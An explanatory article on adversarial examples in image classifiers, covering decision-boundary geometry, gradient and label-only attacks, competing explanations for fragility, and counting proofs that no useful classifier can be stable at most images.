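# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: decision boundaries, rejection, and whether classification can be robust everywhere

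## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers in use are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network labels a large collection of example images correctly, without anyone writing down a rule for telling a cat from a dog. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gives it a wrong or different label. Such images matter for security because attackers can make them, and they limit what anyone can truthfully claim about how a classifier behaves.

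### Images as points, labels as regions

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Image files usually store each value in eight bits, which allows 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart. The input space, the set of all images of a given size and bit depth, is therefore finite, but here the number of images has more than 362,000 digits. An image picked at random from this set would almost certainly look like television static.

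*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) defines a classifier as any function from images to a finite set of labels. A class is the set of all images that receive a given label, so the classes together divide up the whole input space, including images of random static. The definition covers a neural network, a lookup table, and a person who picks labels from a menu. A neural network computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score, so its decision boundary lies where the top two scores tie. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes this boundary from the ground-truth boundary, where the correct label changes. The classifier makes mistakes wherever the two boundaries differ.

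Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a very small example. They train a linear classifier on five numbers. The numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have the label 0, while 0.7 and 1 have the label 1. The learned boundary is near 0.695. The classifier labels all five numbers correctly, but 0.7 is only about 0.005 above the boundary, so a slight decrease changes its predicted label.

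For images, the decision boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions, so its shape is hard to picture. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined it by trying to connect pairs of images with the same label by a path that stays inside that label's region. In one case, the straight line between two photographs crossed four other regions. A very slightly bent path always succeeded, across 1,000 pairs in each of three set-ups, even when one end of the path was an image of static that the researchers had altered until the network labelled it "puma". They checked the paths by sampling closely spaced points along them, which provides good evidence but not proof. The results suggest that each label has one large connected region, which includes many images that don't show the thing named.

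This research often uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values each) in ten classes, such as frog and truck. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discovery of 2013

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the study of attacks on learning systems back to at least 2005. Current work began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. People had assumed that a network which labels new photographs well would also do well on images very close to them. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r that label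 while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine that pushes the image towards the wrong label and penalises the size of the change.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in networks trained on handwritten digits, ImageNet and YouTube frames. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, labelled a whole column of their altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or fewer than two grey levels per value if they measured it as they did for the digits.

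Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On the digits, adversarial changes of about 0.065 per pixel value reduced one network's accuracy to 0%, while noise roughly fifteen times as strong left accuracy at 51%. The altered digits also caused errors in networks they weren't built against. Those built against a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Adversarial examples are therefore too rare for random noise to produce often, but separately trained networks share some of them.

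### Measuring changes and results

Researchers use four norms to measure the size of a change to an image. Suppose an attacker alters three values of an image, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The L0 norm counts the altered values and gives 3. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 0.5. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.2.

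A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight grey levels. Changing every value by the full eight levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, so ε can be interpreted only if the norm is stated.

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 unmodified test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack within the budget then makes it mislabel 40 of those 90, its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. A better attack might make it mislabel 20 more, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the worst changes the budget allows.

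The quality of the attack therefore matters a great deal, especially in tests of a defence. If a defence blurs each image before classifying it, an attack computed on the network without the blur may well fail. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, includes the blur in its calculations and may succeed. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) note in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that adaptive attacks have often shown heuristic defences to be ineffective.

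Adversarial training is a defence that changes the network itself. At each step, the training program takes an image, such as a photograph of a cat, searches within the budget for a version that the current network handles badly, and trains the network to label that version "cat". Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits and reduced the error on ordinary test images to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) described this early form as impractical at the time because the search at every training step took a lot of computation.

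Rejection gives the classifier one more possible output, "no label", written ⊥. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can then return ⊥ for a picture of static.

### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

A classifier is stable at an image, for a given budget, if it gives the same label to every image within that budget. This is called local robustness in the literature. No classifier can be stable at every image, and the argument for this is short.

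An image that the classifier labels "cat" can be turned into one it labels "dog" by changing one value by one grey level at a time. For images of 150,528 values, this takes at most 150,528 × 255 = 38,384,640 steps. Since the label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", some step must be the first to change it from "cat" to another label. The images just before and after that step differ in one value by one grey level. This is the smallest difference two distinct images can have, measuring 1 in the L0 norm and 1/255 in the other three. The classifier is therefore unstable at both images under any budget that permits any change.

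This argument applies to any classifier that gives at least two different labels, so more training data or a better network cannot help. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label is stable at every image.

The walk is shorter under larger budgets. With an L∞ budget of eight grey levels, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to eight levels in each step, so 32 steps are enough to get from any image to any other.

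Several papers note that when inputs vary continuously, a classifier cannot be robust at every input unless it is degenerate, because some points lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Leino and colleagues treat this as obvious. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires stability only at inputs where the network's confidence exceeds some threshold δ, and computes the smallest δ for which this requirement holds. Izza and Marques-Silva go further and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This is true of guarantees for every possible input, which is the definition they criticise, but not of a proof about one particular photograph, which may lie far from any boundary.

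The walk also does not show how many images are unstable. It yields only one fragile pair, and that pair may be uninteresting. Halfway along the walk, the image is the top of a dog photograph above the bottom of a cat photograph, and a person labeling the images would also have to switch labels somewhere along the walk.

A reject label seems to avoid this problem, since the classifier could return ⊥ for the doubtful images in the middle. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* defines a classifier as globally robust if two images within ε of each other never receive different labels, unless one of those labels is ⊥. With a budget of eight grey levels in L∞, the walk from "cat" to "dog" must then pass through at least eight rejected images in a row. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives a method for making any classifier robust in this sense, which keeps the classifier's label wherever one can show that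 it is stable and returns ⊥ everywhere else.

But the output along the walk now goes from "cat" to ⊥ to "dog", and the change from "cat" to ⊥ still happens at a single step. An attacker who cannot change the output from "cat" to "dog" may still be able to change it to ⊥. Whether that is harmless depends on what happens after a refusal and how often refusals occur. The frequency matters because a classifier that returns ⊥ for every image meets the definition without classifying anything.

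### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, "adversarial" has covered both a changed label and a wrong one. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in the literature. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an original image x, c(x) the image's true label, and x′ an altered version of x. Under *prediction change*, x′ is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently from x (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). Under *error region*, x′ is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it (f(x′) ≠ c(x′)). Under *corrupted instance*, x′ is adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the true label of x (f(x′) ≠ c(x)).

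| Situation | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat"; after an invisible change, "dog" | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat labelled "dog" from the start; still "dog" after the change | no | yes | yes |
| Cat labelled "dog" from the start; "cat" after the change | yes | no | no |
| A handwritten 3, altered until it really is an 8; label goes from "3" to "8" | yes | no | yes |
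| The same altered digit; label stays "3" | no | yes | no |

The definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original image and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions usually hold in experiments with accurate classifiers and small perturbation budgets, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as nearly equivalent in practice. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that one can seldom check c(x′), because nobody has labelled the altered images. Researchers therefore normally compute robust accuracy by comparing the classifier's answer with the original image's label, which makes it a corrupted-instance measure.

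The gap can be wide where those conditions fail. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules over a row of on/off switches, such as "answer yes if all the switches on this list are on". Suppose the true rule lists 5 switches and a program has learned a different rule that lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 switches on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 6 to make its answer wrong. When the attacker turns on any of the true rule's 5 switches that are off, the right answer becomes yes, but the learned rule is so stable that it still answers no.

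The choice of definition also determines what an impossibility proof can establish, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues sort the published proofs by definition. Proofs about prediction change can cover even a perfect classifier, but a changed label need not be a mistake. Proofs about the error region do establish mistakes, by showing that small changes push most images into the region where the classifier already errs. These proofs don't apply to a classifier that is always right, because it has no error region. Diochnos and colleagues count this in favour of the error-region definition, since nobody can trick such a classifier into a wrong answer.

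### What an adversarial image refutes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that an argument is valid if there is no case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is not. Such a case is called a countermodel. An adversarial image is similarly a countermodel to a general claim about a classifier, because it meets the claim's conditions but the conclusion fails. The term is borrowed from logic and is not standard in this field.

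One unstable image refutes the claim that a classifier is stable at every image, though it may not refute a weaker claim. The walk shows that every classifier with two labels in use has such an image.

A weaker claim is that the classifier is stable on most images in a class. Dai and Gifford call a class r-robust if at least a fraction r of its images are stable. The input space is so large that even a million unstable images would not refute such a claim. Refuting it takes a counting argument, and such arguments exist for most classes of any classifier. The class "cat" here includes every image the classifier would label "cat", and many of those images may look nothing like a cat.

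People who deploy classifiers usually want them to be stable and correct at most natural images, the sort that cameras produce. The walk argument has no bearing on this, since the fragile pair it finds may lie far from any photograph. A count over the whole input space doesn't settle it either, so the evidence has to come from photographs. Szegedy and colleagues supplied the first such evidence when they found a nearby mislabelled image for every image they tried. This showed that the networks of 2013 were not stable at most natural images, but it left open whether someone could build a classifier that is both stable and correct there.

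## How a small change carries an image across a boundary

The 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues showed that adversarial examples lie close to ordinary photographs, but it did not explain why. Part of the reason can be seen in linear classifiers, which are simple enough to work out by hand.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each value of an image by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. For an image x with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is

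w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The label is "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of images that score exactly zero, and it is flat.

Suppose a photograph has a positive score. Adding a change r to it changes the score by w·r. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that lowers the score most points directly opposite to w, and each unit of its length lowers the score by ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of the list of weights. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length

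|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

which is the L2 distance from the photograph to the boundary. Doubling b and every weight doubles the score but leaves this distance as it was, so a high score alone doesn't put an image far from the boundary.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker lowers the score most by decreasing each value that has a positive weight and increasing each value that has a negative one, always by the full ε. Changing value i lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the whole change lowers it by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

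Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 5. Changing a single value from black to full brightness moves the score by only 0.01. Changing every value by one grey level, 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, which is enough to flip the label. (This ignores values already at 0 or 1 that cannot go further.) The L2 norm of the weights, ‖w‖, is 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 5 / 3.88 ≈ 1.29.

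*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* conjectured that neural networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear function of an image sums one term per pixel value, but whether larger images are easier to attack also depends on how much the weights shrink as the number of values grows.

### Following the gradient of a network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel value, but over short distances its scores change almost as if it had. Let F(x) be the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". The gradient of F at x, written ∇F(x), lists how fast F changes as each pixel value changes. For a small change r,

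F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·r.

The gradient now replaces w, and |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖ estimates the distance to the boundary between "cat" and "dog". Standard software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, from the scores to the pixels.

An attack called DeepFool uses this estimate to search for the smallest change that alters the label. It estimates the distance to the boundary with every other label, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats the calculation because the gradient at the new image is slightly different.

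Other attacks fix the budget and try to do as much damage as possible within it. They use the loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(x + r, y), with no |rᵢ| greater than ε.

If the loss were linear in the image, the answer would be the one already found for linear classifiers, which is to change every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes exactly this change, in a single step:

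x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1.

The loss is not linear, so the best direction at the original image may be poor a few grey levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one. After each step, it moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε at eight grey levels and α at two, a value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, so PGD returns it to 108. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) also use steps of ε/4 and take 50 of them. They run the attack from five starting points because a single run can get stuck.

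### An attack that sees only the label

All these methods need the network's gradient, and an attacker who is dealing with somebody else's system usually can't compute it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, built the Boundary Attack for someone who can submit images and see nothing but the label that comes back. With f(x) again standing for the label, the problem is to

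minimise ‖x′ − x‖, with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The attack starts from an image that is far from x and already has a different label, such as a picture of static, and moves it closer to x. Each round begins with a small random sideways move that keeps the distance to x the same. If the label still differs from that of x, the program moves the image slightly towards x and checks the label again. It undoes any move that gives the image the same label as x. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the image on the far side, so the program shortens its steps when far fewer than half succeed. It stops when the steps towards x have shrunk to almost nothing.

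One run started with an image of a dalmatian and had a photograph of a cat as its target. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat in the image, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

Attacking a network without gradients takes far more computation. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, whereas DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Going by the median squared distances that Brendel and colleagues report, the Boundary Attack's changes were only about 15% longer than DeepFool's and about a third as long as those of a single-step gradient attack. The Boundary Attack also worked on two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities, though most of the changes there were larger and some were faintly visible.

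The Boundary Attack is a useful check on defences that only disable the gradient. Defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its gradients are close to zero, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on networks trained this way, the changes it needed were only about 8% larger than usual for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10, so the boundary was still close to the images.

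### Why random noise seldom does the same

In the linear example, a change of one grey level per value moved the score by 5.9 because every change pushed it in the same direction. If each value instead goes up or down by coin toss, most of the pushes cancel, and the score typically shifts by ‖w‖/255 ≈ 0.015. To move the score by 5, random changes would have to be about 1.29 per value, more than the whole range from black to full brightness.

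The ratio between the two shifts is √150,528, or about 388, because only movement perpendicular to a flat boundary brings an image closer to it. If an image has d values, a step of length 1 in a random direction has d components whose squares add up to 1, so its component in any one direction is typically about 1/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to cross the boundary.

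Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers and for any classifier whose boundary curves gently enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point while staying on one side of it. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, but must be small where the boundary bends sharply. The proof requires the radius to exceed the image's distance from the boundary by a factor that grows with d, which is a demanding condition.

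The theorem also covers attackers who are partly restricted. If an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls from √d to √(d/m), so an attacker with a random 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum. *Robustness of classifiers* reports tests of this formula on four networks with 1,000 images each. For m between d/100 and d/4, the average change needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. In another test, the attacker could combine only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various sizes and positions. A combination too faint to see made a network label an image "pineapple".

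There is less evidence for noise that is random in every direction. The measurements stop at m = d/100, and the theorem's constants are loose when m is 1, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. The 2013 digit experiments do fit the theorem, since their images have 784 values, which gives a factor of √784 = 28, well above the fifteenfold noise that the network partly withstood.

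### The shape of the regions

Nobody can compute the curvature of a large network's whole boundary, so the 2016 study used two-dimensional slices through it. In these slices, the boundary between any two labels looked almost straight, with sharp corners only where a third label's region met the other two.

In their later work on the geometry of deep networks, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small networks, at the boundary points closest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, which were largely the same from one image to the next. The researchers collected 200 of these curved directions from just 100 training images, and the boundary near other images was also curved along them.

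The networks are also most sensitive in these directions. In one network, adversarial changes had 64% of their length within the 200 shared directions. Random noise had 25%, about what one would expect by chance for 200 directions out of 3,072, and the difference between two photographs had only 10%. Moving from one photograph towards another therefore mostly avoids the sensitive directions. This helps explain why the paths described earlier were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

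Some of those paths ended at adversarial images, so these images probably don't sit in isolated pockets that better training could remove. But the regions are not convex, since a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label only about 80% of the time, and blends of more images kept it less often.

None of this explains why training puts the boundary there. In the linear example, the question is why the total size of the weights is so large compared with the scores of ordinary images. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

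### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the label. For example, a slight regularity in fur texture might be more common in photographs of cats. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and a tiny change to the image can erase a faint pattern or add one that belongs to another class.

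*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises the key experiment, in which researchers altered images until a network mislabelled each one, then recorded the wrong label as though it were right. A picture of a cat with an invisible change might be recorded as a "dog". To a person, the whole collection would look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly labelled ordinary, unaltered images. If the changes had only exploited a quirk of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

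Gorton and Lewis accept this result but interpret it differently. They suggest that the changes contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another inside the network, and that a new network trained on these mixtures learns something about each feature. They did not test this interpretation. It also assumes that the new network mixes its features in much the same way as the old one, since otherwise it could not learn from the mixtures.

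Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is fragile depends on how a network represents it, so the same pattern in a photograph can be robust in one network and fragile in another.

### Features that share directions

This objection comes from work on superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has numbers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer of m numbers has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

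Take three features in a layer of two numbers, with their directions 120° apart. The overlap between any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. In general the reading of feature j is

its own strength + the sum, over every other feature i, of (strength of i) × (overlap of i and j).

Only a few features are active in an ordinary photograph, so the second part stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose overlaps all push the reading in the same direction. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixel values.

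Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. The rarer each feature was in the training data, the more features the network packed in, and the easier it was to attack. Vulnerability dipped only where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

They had to rely on indirect evidence for a full-sized network, since nobody knows how to adjust its superposition directly. They took versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of various strengths. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each one, which is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less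 superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable to attack.

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task where they could work out the correct label after any change to the input. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. Attacks succeeded when the network had to pass its information through fewer numbers than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when it had one number for each class. This is strong evidence for the toy task, although a network with one number per class can also learn the rule exactly, in which case it has no adversarial examples of the kind they counted.

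They also report that the changes PGD found pointed in almost exactly the direction their formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak support for the theory, because the network in this task is linear and the formula gives the gradient of the network's score difference, which any good gradient attack will follow.

When the input numbers were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack designed for one network also worked on another only 5% of the time. The arrangements were nearly identical when the inputs were strongly correlated, and the rate rose to 98%.

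Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of a narrow layer just before the final scores in image classifiers. They checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb while changing an image's label from, for example, "truck" to "car". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten, although the classes hardly overlapped, so something else must have made those networks fragile. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

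### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Another explanation concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed that when a network predicts a number and fits noisy training data very closely, a smooth fit takes many more parameters than a rough one. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to classifiers, whose output is never smooth because it jumps from one label to another. It replaces smoothness with the average L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, written S.

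A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Some training labels are effectively random, because of mistakes or ambiguous images. A classifier with a large S can't change its label often enough to match many random labels, and the chance that any particular one matches n of them is roughly e^(−ndS²), leaving out constants. A family of networks with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinct classifiers. For one of them to succeed, p must be at least about ndS², so

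S can be at most about √(p / (nd)).

If a classifier has about as many parameters as training images, S is at most about 1/√d, which is tiny for images. Keeping S at a fixed size takes about n × d parameters. That is about 150 million for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and about 180 billion for ImageNet, with 150,528 values per photograph.

These figures are only a guide, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. If natural images vary in far fewer than d ways, the requirement falls accordingly. The proof also assumes concentration of measure, which may not hold for real photographs. It applies only to networks that fit their training labels better than any classifier in the family could fit new data.

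von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 until they labelled at least 99% of the training images correctly. The average distance to the boundary, which they estimated with attacks, grew with width. That agrees with the theory, but a wider network also has more room for its features, so superposition predicts the same trend. The theorem also works in one direction only. It shows that small networks of this kind must be fragile, and leaves open whether training makes large ones robust.

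### Telling the explanations apart

One test would be to remove the faint patterns from the training images and change nothing else. If fragile features are the main cause, ordinary training should then produce a much more robust network. If superposition is the main cause, the network should stay fragile as long as it represents more features than it has dimensions.

A second test would vary the space available for features while keeping the number of parameters nearly constant. The narrow layer in the image experiments nearly allows this, because widening it from two numbers to ten adds only about 3,000 weights to a network of roughly 21 million. The smallest successful attack should grow as the layer widens if superposition is the explanation, but should barely change if parameter count is. The correlations that Stevinson and colleagues report describe the direction of attacks rather than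 their size, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Another comparison would test whether attacks transfer between two networks trained on the same photographs but forced by the training procedure to arrange their features differently. Attacks should still transfer if they exploit patterns in the photographs, and should mostly fail if they exploit the arrangement of features. Correcting the noisy labels would test the explanation based on parameter count, because the limit on S disappears when there is no noise to fit.

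The toy task shows that networks can be vulnerable without faint patterns or noisy labels. Every input number in it is real evidence for a class and every label follows an exact rule, yet the compressed networks were easy to attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, suggests the rule that turns the last layer into a label as another possible cause. An ordinary network computes a weighted sum for each class. Wang replaced this with a rule that picks the class whose average position in the last layer is nearest to the image's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then held up much better under very small attacks, but the new rule was worse at separating similar classes.

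Several causes may well operate in the same network, which makes any single test hard to interpret. An attack succeeds through whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Removing the cause responsible for the nearest boundary may therefore improve robustness very little, because another boundary may lie only slightly further away.

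## Whether any classifier can be stable over all possible images

The walk from "cat" to "dog" finds one fragile pair of images. Dai and Gifford proved the much stronger result that, for any classifier, nearly all images are fragile in every class except at most one. The only condition, stated in the abstract of *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers* (2023), the published version of their 2021 paper, is that the class fills at most half of the input space. The result holds however the classifier works, because the proof relies only on counting images.

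### Images and their neighbours

The proof treats all images of a given size as points in a Hamming graph, where a link joins any two images that differ in exactly one value. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 38 million neighbours. The shortest path between two images has one link for each value in which they differ, so distance in the graph is the L0 distance.

For example, a black-and-white image of 3 × 3 pixels has nine pixels, so there are 512 such images. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dark" if at most four of its pixels are white. Half of the images, 256, are then dark: 1 has no white pixels, 9 have one, 36 have two, 84 have three and 126 have four. An image with four white pixels becomes "bright" when one more turns white, so only the 130 dark images with three or fewer (51% of the class) keep their label under any single-pixel change. Only 46 (18%) keep it under any two changes,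 and 10 (4%) under any three.

No other choice of 256 images would do better. In *Some New Solutions of a Discrete Isoperimetric Problem in the Hamming Space*, Bezrukov calls an image in a set an inner vertex if all its neighbours are in the set too, and asks which sets of a given size have the most inner vertices. The mathematician L. H. Harper had found one best set for every size almost fifty years earlier, though other sets sometimes tie with his. For half of the 512 images, Harper's set is a ball like the "dark" class, which contains every image within four changes of solid black.

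Many dark images are fragile because most images have close to the average number of white pixels. The effect gets stronger as images grow. If each of 150,528 values is 0 or 1 at random, about 75,264 will be 1, give or take roughly 194. Nearly all images therefore lie within a few hundred changes of the line between "dark" and "bright", although solid black and solid white are 150,528 changes apart. In such a space, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half of it, a property called concentration of measure.

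### From growth to fragility

When each value in an image can have more than two levels, Dai and Gifford use a later theorem of Harper's about how fast sets grow in a Hamming graph. Let d be the number of values in an image and c any positive number. A set of images can be enlarged by adding every image that differs from one of its members in at most 2 + c√d values. If the enlarged set fills no more than half the input space, it is more than ½e^(2c²) times as large as the original.

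With d = 150,528 and c ≈ 1.63, the number of changes is 634 and the growth factor is 100. Suppose that a class fills at most half the space and that 1% of its images are stable against any change to 634 values. Every image within 634 changes of a stable image then has the same label, so it belongs to the class. But these images are more than 100 times as numerous as the stable ones, so they would outnumber the whole class, which is impossible. Fewer than 1% of the class's images can therefore be stable.

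The same steps prove the general theorem that, for any c, in a class that fills at most half the input space, the share of images that are stable against 2 + c√d changed values is less than 2e^(−2c²). This bound falls to half the class at about 325 changes and to one image in a million at 1,047.

Diochnos and colleagues had already used this kind of geometry on binary strings, but their result requires an error region that fills a fixed share of the space. Dai and Gifford's theorem holds even if the classifier makes no errors, and no matter how small the class is. One of the lemmas in their proof implies that the largest possible share of stable images falls as the class shrinks.

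### The limit for common image sizes

The table gives the smallest changes for which the theorem guarantees that fewer than 1% of images in such a class are stable. All figures are for colour images with 256 levels per value.

| Image size | Values in the image | Changed values (L0) | Share of all values | L2 change | Typical L2 distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 93 | 3.0% | 3.7 | 23 |
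| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 634 | 0.42% | 6.3 | 159 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,822 | 0.09% | 16.8 | 710 |

Doubling the width of an image quadruples the number of values but only doubles the number of changes an attacker needs, so the limit becomes a smaller fraction of the image as images grow. The L1 limit equals the L0 limit because no value can change by more than 1. For 224 × 224 images, the L1 limit is 634, while two random images typically differ by about 50,000 in L1 distance.

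Photographs are a little closer together than random images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs of this size is about 130, and the largest possible distance between any two images is about 388. A change of 6.3 is also small compared with these distances.

### Classifying by brightness

Dai and Gifford show that some classifiers are not much more fragile than the theorem requires, at least when a change is measured by the number of values altered. Their example is again the brightness rule, which adds up all the values of an image and returns 0 if the total is less than d/2 and 1 otherwise.

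For a random 224 × 224 colour image, the total is about 75,264, give or take 112. Half of the dark images fall short of the dividing line by less than about 76. An attacker can make up the difference by turning 76 black values to full brightness, and random static contains nearly 600 black values to choose from. About 1% of the dark images fall short by 290 or more, so they are stable against any change to fewer than 290 values. The theorem's limit for 1% is 634, only about twice as high. (These estimates rely on the bell curve. The guarantee that Dai and Gifford prove without it is lower, about 94 changes.)

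Both the limit and the brightness rule's stability grow in proportion to the width of the image, so nobody can prove a universal limit that grows much more slowly. Anyone who wants to show that altering, say, ten values can change a particular network's classification will have to use some fact about that network.

The brightness rule's labels are fragile because most images have totals close to the threshold. Changing 76 values moves the total by only about 0.1%, but that can be enough to change the label. Dai and Gifford leave open how their results apply to models that return a graded score instead of a label.

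### Why finer grey levels make a difference

The limit on changed values doesn't depend on the number of levels per value, but the L2 norm of the change depends on it strongly. Under the brightness rule with only two levels, black and white, an attacker must change about 131 values to flip the class of a typical dark image, and the L2 norm of that change is √131 ≈ 11.4. With 256 levels, the attacker can raise about 19,300 values by one grey level each, for an L2 norm of only 0.55. With unlimited levels, the attacker can spread the change over every value, and the norm falls to about 0.2.

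Dai and Gifford prove a similar result for every classifier. They treat each image as a cube in a continuous space, with sides 1/256 long, and give every point in the cube the image's label. If a class fills at most half of this space, fewer than 1% of its points keep their label under every L2 change of up to 3.26, whatever the number of pixels. To apply this to a real image, they move from the image to a random point in its cube, then up to 3.26 to a point with a different label, and then to the image whose cube contains that point. For 224 × 224 images, the first and last steps are each at most 388/256 ≈ 1.52 long, so the total change is at most 1.52 + 3.26 + 1.52 ≈ 6.3.

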